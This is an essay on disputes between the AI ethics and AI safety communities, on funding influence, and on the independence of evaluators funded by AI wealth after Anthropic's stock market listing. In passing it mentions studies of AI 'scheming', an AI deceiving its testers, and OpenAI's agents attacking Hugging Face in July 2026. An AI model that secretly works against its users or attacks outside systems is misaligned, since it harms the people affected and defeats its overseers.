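AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team, but she lost the job in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about large language models. According to TIME, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In late 2022 Wired published her article "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'".

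*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites that article for what it calls the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on unlikely but enormous dangers takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised groups suffer now. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with dangers that may never arrive.

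The argument is weakest on funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn came to AI through effective altruism or a fear of extinction, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for research on biased software. Other foundations do pay for it. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI work meant to protect rights, democracy and workers. The three main AI safety funds spent about $80 million that year, though the pledge may cover several years.

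As for talent, Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers on ethics and 2,874 on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics research has survived, but three of the conferences specialise in ethics or safety, and nobody knows how many more ethics papers there would have been without competition from safety research.

The critics have a better case about lawmakers' attention. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast episode, Hendrix (2024) interviewed several of them and recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked each guest at one of his AI forums for their probability of doom. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told him that lawmakers who spend their limited time on speculative risks put off problems that already have proposed, testable solutions.

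Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim on the public in three online experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. People who read about AI as a threat to human existence worried more about catastrophe, but they did not worry less about immediate harms. The experiments can't show how a Senate committee divides its limited time between the two.

Safety researchers, in turn, complain that a call for "justice", even if it is right, doesn't tell an engineer what to change in a program. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Some of the two groups' work still overlaps. Ethics researchers want companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and safety researchers want to know what goes on inside a model. Neither group can get far while the model is opaque.

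### TESCREAL and eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader argument in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. Torres had spent ten years in the circles the paper criticises, working largely on AI safety. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by greatly extending their lives. Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism. Singularitarians want to bring about machines that overtake human intelligence, and cosmists look forward to spreading through space.

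Torres said in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they used the acronym because listing every person's connections to each movement would have made the paper unmanageable. Torres's example was Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism with close ties to both rationalists and effective altruists. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the link with eugenics.

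Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history as two waves of eugenics, the first trying to control who had children and the second hoping to improve people with new technology. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, connects the two waves because he was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

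The link to eugenics is real, but an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, yet researchers who measure racial bias in software rightly use statistics every day. Similarly, a biologist's views in 1957 have no bearing on whether a powerful AI would deceive the people testing it.

The critics' claim that the attitudes persist matters more, and they have some evidence for it. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people have more children, although he did not think this would have time to matter. In 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email that contained a racial slur and a claim that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. Transformer's *The perils of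 AI safety’s insularity* notes that LessWrong still hosts posts on "techno-eugenics". A donor might reasonably not want to support people who hold such views, but the evidence concerns particular people and posts, and doesn't show how common the views are among people working on AI safety.

Defenders mostly attack the label "TESCREAL". Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* compares it to a national stereotype, which reduces a varied group of people to one type. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes it as a name for loosely connected beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and asks whether it is informative. The label does describe Bostrom, who fits several of its letters. It is much less useful, though, for predicting what somebody wants done about AI, because it covers people who want to build AGI as fast as possible, people who want governments to stop it, and people who joined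 effective altruism to buy bed nets. The organisation Globaia, in its notes on the paper, adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Torres made the same concession to Hendrix, mentioning contacts at DeepMind who are critical of the ideologies.

Torres also objects to how longtermists use the word "extinction". They often count our descendants as part of humanity, even those technology has changed beyond recognition. Homo sapiens could then disappear without humanity going extinct, and a future in which people stayed as they are might count as an existential catastrophe. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's definition, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The objection gives donors a good reason to ask what future a charity is working toward, but it has less force against the many supporters who leave the distant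 future out of the argument and simply don't want an AI to kill everyone.

### Did the worriers start the race?

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains the behavior of fossil fuel companies, but at most half the behavior of AI companies. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic first encountered the idea of superintelligence in the movements Torres describes. Torres thinks that without those movements "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

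The critics' strongest charge is that people who warned about AI helped speed up its development, and some of the evidence comes from the accused. Torres points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, got to know Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's Summit in 2010, and he became one of their first investors. Tallinn invested too. Thiel and Tallinn, the best-known donors to a charity that warned about AI, were thus also funding a company that was trying to build it. Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI came later and probably did little to speed up its work, if Moskovitz is right that OpenAI had other backers.

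Some people in AI safety accept part of this criticism. McLean (2024) interviewed seventeen experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. The mistakes they thought their community had made included helping to cause a race and relying too much on theoretical arguments.

It is much harder to show that nobody else would have started the race. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. According to Transformer, a language model then needed only a handful of specialised chips, so a university could have made the same breakthrough. A program that writes fluent text and computer code would then have attracted investors whatever its makers believed about the singularity. The early believers probably brought the race forward by some years. By their own reasoning, this did serious harm because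 it left less time for safety research.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society gave Hendrix the example of a program that only diagnoses disease. In 2012, Karnofsky similarly expected that specialised tools would come first and would be safer. MIRI, which the critics regard as part of the problem, now wants a halt to more powerful general systems. If the two sides discussed policy rather than each other, they would agree on a good deal.

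### How the community formed

Ahmed had noticed people with these ideas at AI events when she was a graduate student at Berkeley. They were close-knit and well placed, but not mainstream. When Sam Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she expected it to help them. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), she and four colleagues at Princeton set out to describe the community and asked how its social, intellectual and organisational practices keep it going. Princeton CITP lists the colleagues as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang.

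An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge, such as laboratory biologists' trust in repeated experiments. Ahmed and colleagues looked for such habits in web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

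Their introduction imagines a computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career reducing the risks of AI. She builds language models at a technology company, and in the evenings she reads papers on how to make them safer that other members have posted. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what journalists and governments think about AI.

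Forecasts produced within the community also guide its money. For example, Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 helped justify making AI safety a priority. The FTX Future Fund invited disagreement from anyone, with unusually generous prizes of up to $1.5 million, but to win, an argument had to substantially change the fund's own probabilities about AI.

Much of this is also true of ordinary sciences. Physicists, for example, have their own journals, career advisers and prizes, and mostly learn what to believe from other physicists. Describing how people came to hold a belief can't show that the belief is false, and the study doesn't claim it can. One LessWrong reader who saw the abstract and introduction complained that they couldn't find the main takeaway.

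Disclosure is a more specific problem, because readers can't allow for a funder's influence if they don't know who the funder is. When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the community had rules like those for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found the opposite, forum posts in which people advised one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She had also met computer science professors who took Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

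### Does insularity make the research worse?

People inside the field have confirmed much of what the sociologists describe. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends, colleagues and partners at the organisations they work with. Funders' influence over research could be hard to see in such a setting, because researchers would learn what funders like without being told.

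One possible example of the money's influence is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and traced it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Some language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover methods that already exist. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained its appeal to academics more lightheartedly: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But this enthusiasm has not stopped Google DeepMind from since cutting back some of its own work on the subject.

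Critics also worry that researchers see what they expect to see. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users, with attempts fifty years earlier to teach apes language. Researchers who were fond of their apes had read too much into the animals' gestures. Summerfield's team thought most safety researchers were sincere, but noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers on scheming and already expected superhuman AI soon. The team wanted better experiments because they took the danger seriously.

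The community defends bypassing peer review by saying it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects superhuman AI within two years may see little point in waiting for reviewers. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, heard weaker reasons in 2023. Researchers told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, or that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper.

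Navaie (2026) has begun to measure the consequences in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, using a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. The sample is very small, though if a quarter of all alignment papers reported such checks, a random sample of ten would include no such papers only about one time in eighteen. The pilot has no comparison group, so independent checks may be nearly as rare in the rest of AI research. Donors would still have reason for concern, because a mistake about whether a very powerful system is safe could do far more harm than one about how well a program labels photographs.

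### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between the two fields by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held from 2020 to 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. These papers had 20,690 authors, but the coauthorship network includes only the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

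They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the fields is counted once in the total but also once in each group's figure. Together, the percentages imply that of every hundred collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between the two fields. If the same people had paired up at random, roughly half of the collaborations would have been between the fields.

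The division is therefore less complete than the headline suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but under their definition, 51% of the authors in this network had done some of both. Someone who writes only on safety could never share a paper with someone who writes only on ethics, because the paper would have to belong to both fields. The people behind the 17 crossings therefore can't all be specialists.

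Roytburg and Miller also claim that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this concentration arises because a few researchers in any field write with many others. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

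The study can't show whether donors caused the separation, because it measures co-authorship, not funding. The two groups also differ in training, methods and politics. Researchers in any two neighbouring subjects would probably work mostly with others in their own subject, and Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with another such pair. To show that money had an effect, somebody would have to check whether researchers stopped working with the other group after they received grants.

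### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for senators who were drafting AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows would focus lawmakers' attention on distant catastrophes and steer them towards rules, such as licences for advanced AI, that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

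That December, Politico reported that RAND, a research institute that advises the government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND had also helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government.

Horizon says that it takes no stand on policy, that offices choose their own fellows and that donors have no say in where fellows are placed. Congress has accepted fellows paid by outside sources for decades, largely because its offices can't afford many scientists. The same month as the RAND story, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society.

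These answers address orders from donors, which nobody had shown to exist, but not selection. If most of a programme's applicants learned about AI from the same forums and courses, its fellows may think alike without being told what to think. A senator with one adviser who understands AI will hear that adviser's worries first. The best remedy is probably for other foundations to fund more advisers from more places, which would cost them very little.

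Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist charities spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views this crowds out. He gave no source. If a fellow costs $150,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for more than 60 fellows, far more than Politico had counted, so the figure is either too high or includes other programmes.

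Even at $10 million, the sum would be small beside what the industry spends. Meta alone reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Comparing spending slightly understates the donors' influence, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings. But the gap still makes it hard to believe that a few philanthropists are taking over Washington. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, make a broader criticism of everyone who funds and develops AI and of the networks of wealth and power they try to sustain.

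### Regulatory capture and the Trump administration

"Regulatory capture" happens when an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. A licensing requirement might benefit large AI companies in this way. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. The large company can then support the rule, look responsible and face less competition.

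Critics on the left suspected safety donors of helping the companies in this way, and critics on the right later made the same charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from the California law it backed, so the start-ups Sacks wanted to protect would not have to comply.

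An earlier fight in California is better evidence on whether donors were working for the industry, because donors and companies took different sides. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored a stricter bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave only qualified support after winning changes. The governor vetoed it.

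By 2026 the movement's opponents in the administration were using "effective altruism" as an insult for almost any objection to using AI freely. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. The refusal concerned what soldiers and police might do with AI, which is much closer to what AI ethics researchers worry about than to a fear of extinction.

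The attack also shows the limits of donors' spending on advisers, who lose their influence when the people they advise lose an election. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, including the parts that RAND had helped to shape.

### Did money buy the attention?

Two explanations fit the rise of concern about AI. Donors may have paid for forums, fellowships and research until their private worry looked like common sense, or they may have backed a worry that later events made common. If money bought the attention, concern should follow the grants and be rare among people who never received one. If events caused the concern, it should jump when AI systems do something alarming, including among people with no link to the donors and people who lose by speaking up.

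*Building the field of AI safety* says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. It credits some of this growth to public interest but much of it to deliberate recruiting and training. Because the paper argues for such efforts, it may overstate their effect. Applications to MATS, a largely donor-funded training programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applications grew much faster than places did, so donors can't have created the demand simply by funding more places.

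Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, offer better evidence that events, rather than donors' money, raised concern about AI. Neither owed his career to these donors. Both became publicly alarmed in 2023 after seeing what the new language models could do, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. That May they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Donors had helped fund the statement through the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, but they did not pay people to sign.

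The share of Americans more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life also rose, from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center surveys. The timing of the rise fits the arrival of ChatGPT well, but the survey question covers worries about jobs and false information as well as catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and no grantmaker arranged it. That September, Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn the public, and Amodei then called for a slowdown that might cost the company a great deal of money. At first sight, donors could not have bought testimony like this.

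But AI company staff are a poor test of whether alarm spreads without the donors' network, because many of them came through it. 80,000 Hours spent years advising people to take such jobs, and Ahmed and colleagues had already described how the community's members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Amodei had advised Karnofsky since 2011, and later Open Philanthropy. He was not yet convinced in 2011, though, when he told Tallinn that there might be no bomb to defuse. He had heard the arguments for fifteen years from people he knew well, but he also grew more worried while building the technology. A cynic could add that a slowdown would benefit a company already near the front.

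The money's effect on Congress would be easier to measure. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably interested in AI already, so comparing them with all other offices would exaggerate the effect. But some offices ask for a fellow and don't get one, and researchers could compare those with the offices that do. They could follow both groups for a few years and count the hearings, questions and bills on catastrophic risk and on present harms such as bias. If the offices with fellows did more about catastrophic risk and less about present harms, that would be evidence for the critics' claim of distraction. If both groups turned to AI at the same time and in the same way, events would explain the change better than the fellowships would.

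## Can organisations funded by AI wealth judge AI companies?

In late 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and in January 2021 they founded Anthropic, which also builds advanced AI. Financial Express' *How much will Anthropic's 7 co-founders each pocket* (2026) lists the seven co-founders as Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei and Olah had advised Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, by reviewing MIRI's papers in 2016.

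AI safety donors were among Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. FTX invested $500 million soon afterwards and came to own roughly 8% of the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. FTX's administrators sold those shares in 2024.

Holden Karnofsky is the closest link between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. He married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, in 2017. He stopped running Open Philanthropy in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety planning. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes other ties. Dario Amodei, Clark and the researcher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was once married to William MacAskill. In early 2026 nearly thirty Anthropic employees registered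 for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, and those who registered make up less than 1% of Anthropic's current staff of 5,300.

Some of the founders were interested in charity long before they had much to give. Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei discussed which causes could do the most good during a car ride they shared as doctoral students. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post on GiveWell's blog about his donations. Their interest was probably sincere, but that doesn't rule out a conflict of interest.

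### Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that any large return would go back into philanthropy, and that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave it $30 million in 2017.

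They have not named the nonprofit, and nobody seems to have published a newer estimate, but we can make a rough one. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and around $350 billion after a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia that November. If Forbes used the lower valuation, the stake was about 0.27% of the company and would be worth about $4.1 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing. If Forbes used the higher one, the stake would be worth about $2.1 billion. Both results are probably somewhat too high, because Anthropic has since issued new shares and the nonprofit may have sold some of its own.

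The transfer means Moskovitz and Tuna won't get richer if Anthropic's shares rise. But the nonprofit will still have more to give away, and someone who cares about charity may find that hard to ignore. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved, $4 billion would save about 700,000 people.

### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised more than $107 billion, including private sales, in what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the biggest listing in history. At that price, Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion counting stock options and other shares that employees have yet to receive, and about $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

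The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so at $83 a share the pledge is worth $112 billion, the figure KSL reports. Each dollar change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.3 billion. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which made the pledge worth about $131 billion.

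Many employees have also promised to donate shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and matches newer employees' donations one to one. About half the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion.

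In October Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund, which is to receive 5% of the company's shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which could give to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. None of the fund's shares will go to lobbying or political giving.

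The table converts these promises to the listing price of $83 a share.

| Source of the money | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | The co-founders |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic, under rules it has yet to announce |
| Company's matching shares | $46 billion | Employees, through the gifts they make |
| Employees' own pledges | $20 billion | Employees |

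Together they come to about $248 billion, or nearly 17% of the company. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes.

Charities can't spend most of this money yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will put them into donor-advised funds, where the money may stay for years. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". The shares could also fall. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, but after technology shares fell in November, some were considering $1.1 trillion.

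The OpenAI Foundation, which holds OpenAI's charitable money, owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes protection against the dangers of AI. Olson puts its stake at about $130 billion, which is 26% of OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. But OpenAI is reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $325 billion. If the foundation paid for a critical study of OpenAI's models, the study might reduce the value of the foundation's largest asset.

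### The case of Redwood Research

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate: Redwood Research, and METR, which measures what AI models can do. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, so the money that paid for its work came mostly from people who had invested in OpenAI's closest rival.

This could bias the work even if Coefficient asked for nothing in return. Researchers who know where their money comes from might look harder for faults at OpenAI than at Anthropic. They might word a finding about Anthropic more gently, or take longer to publish it. Grantmakers could also affect the results without speaking to the researchers, by renewing grants to people whose conclusions they find reasonable.

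Any bias in the Hugging Face case could go either way. A harsh report might send OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, but it might also lead to regulations that slow both companies. OpenAI chose the investigators, and presumably would not have picked anyone it expected to be unfair. Letting the company choose creates a different problem, which changing Redwood's funders would not solve. Investigators need a company's permission to see its internal records, and a company that dislikes their report may not invite them back.

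Stan makes a broader claim, that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a contract whose value follows the price of something else. The claim describes Redwood's present funding poorly. Redwood's grant is a fixed sum, and Moskovitz and Tuna had about $21 billion in their foundation and his personal fortune in late 2025. The Anthropic shares, at $2 billion to $4 billion, would be a modest addition, and Coefficient could still easily pay for Redwood if they became worthless. The claim better fits the money expected in future. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

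An evaluator funded by an AI company's shareholders would have less to lose from a fall in the share price than from offending its donors. Suppose it hopes to receive $50 million from Anthropic's shareholders over several years, and publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%. The fall might cost it about $500,000. If the report offended the donors, it could lose the whole $50 million.

The donors have more reason to care about Anthropic's share price. A 1% fall takes about $1.1 billion off the co-founders' pledge, some thirty times Redwood's grant. A donor who planned to spend that money on vaccines could sincerely come to believe that a doubtful finding about Anthropic should go unpublished.

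### Do the evaluators depend on Anthropic?

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes METR and Redwood as part of a network of effective altruists who worked to win public support for slowing AI. It traces the grants, former jobs and political donations of people in several organisations. One of these is Encode AI, which receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and which helped organise a July letter from 1,300 AI company employees asking for a slowdown.

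Some of the evidence is weak. It includes people's accounts on the EA Forum, which anyone can open, and the claim that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, though he is one of several founders and doesn't run it. Grants are better evidence, since an organisation that depends on a few like-minded funders has a reason to keep them happy. But grants show dependence on those funders, not on Anthropic's share price.

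METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has also received a large grant through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. This answers the charge that companies buy METR's verdicts, but some of its donors may still own Anthropic shares. A critic would need to know how much of METR's budget comes from those donors before claiming that it depends on Anthropic's share price.

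Epoch AI's funding is easier to check because the organisation publishes the amounts its donors give. It depends heavily on Coefficient, but it could survive a fall in Anthropic's shares for the same reason Redwood could.

Other critics think the donors are too friendly to Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is hard to reconcile with the Stanford Review's charge, since a slowdown would probably reduce Anthropic's growth. The two could be consistent if a slowdown protected the leading companies from competitors, but the complete halt Elmore wants would not protect any company's profits.

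Tallinn's giving is evidence against the simplest version of Elmore's charge. He invested early in Anthropic, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main channel for giving, offered to match donations to MIRI, which wants governments to stop such companies from building more powerful AI. But he made his fortune before Anthropic existed and had supported MIRI for years. An employee whose salary, savings and friends all come from Anthropic may well give differently. Transformer quotes a forum commenter who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and thinks MIRI and PauseAI are unlikely to receive much of the money.

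Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". This is a reasonable strategy if companies would refuse to do anything that did slow them down. But it requires the least sacrifice from Anthropic's shareholders, who include his wife, so outsiders have good reason to want a second opinion.

### What would guard against bias?

Karnofsky led the work on the safety policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. It recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself raised a problem with this on LessWrong, where he wrote that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit could therefore have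 no shares in Anthropic but still hope for donations from shareholders.

Anthropic's governance has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested" people who choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that at least two members had ties to effective altruism, one of them Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy with Amodei. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Karnofsky had been a visiting scholar. None of this shows that the trustees have done anything wrong, but people with no financial stake can still be reluctant to embarrass their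 friends.

Donors can reduce this problem by letting someone else choose who gets the money. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the institute chooses which projects to fund and that OpenAI says its gift has no influence on those choices. Researchers who criticise OpenAI therefore don't have to ask it for their next grant. But OpenAI could decline to give again if it disliked the results, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not be fully neutral.

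Donors could go further in several ways:

- They could pay evaluators in cash for five years in advance, so that nothing an evaluator published would affect its income during that time.
- The nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares could sell them and invest in a broad range of companies.
- Evaluators could insist on the right to publish whatever they find, and could disclose which of their main donors own shares in AI companies.
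- They could limit how much of their budget comes from any one donor. GiveWell already does this for its operating costs, with a limit of one-fifth, but Redwood would need several new funders to meet such a rule.

Disclosure is the easiest of these protections. Transformer's article on Anthropic's wealth, for example, discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder and that two other subjects of the article have given money to its publisher. Readers can then judge whether the article favours these funders too much. The best protection would be money from governments or foundations with no AI shares, but they have so far funded little of this work. If evaluators refused AI wealth before other funders replaced it, they would be more independent but too small to investigate much.

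### How charities and donors are preparing

Charities have been planning for the new money since before the listing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth, such as recipients who have no phone. The charity offers them one for about $15, usually deducted from their first payment, and has raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones.

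Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more. He expects newly rich donors to have charities "knocking down their door", so he has tried to approach them slowly. Several organisations offer to choose where these donors' money goes. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds for particular causes, and Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project provide similar services.

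Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at SecureBio, suggested in December 2025 that existing donors should give sooner. Suppose a charity lacks the money for one excellent project and several mediocre ones. A $10,000 gift today helps pay for the excellent project. If Anthropic's employees are going to fund that project next year anyway, the same gift made later would go to a mediocre one.

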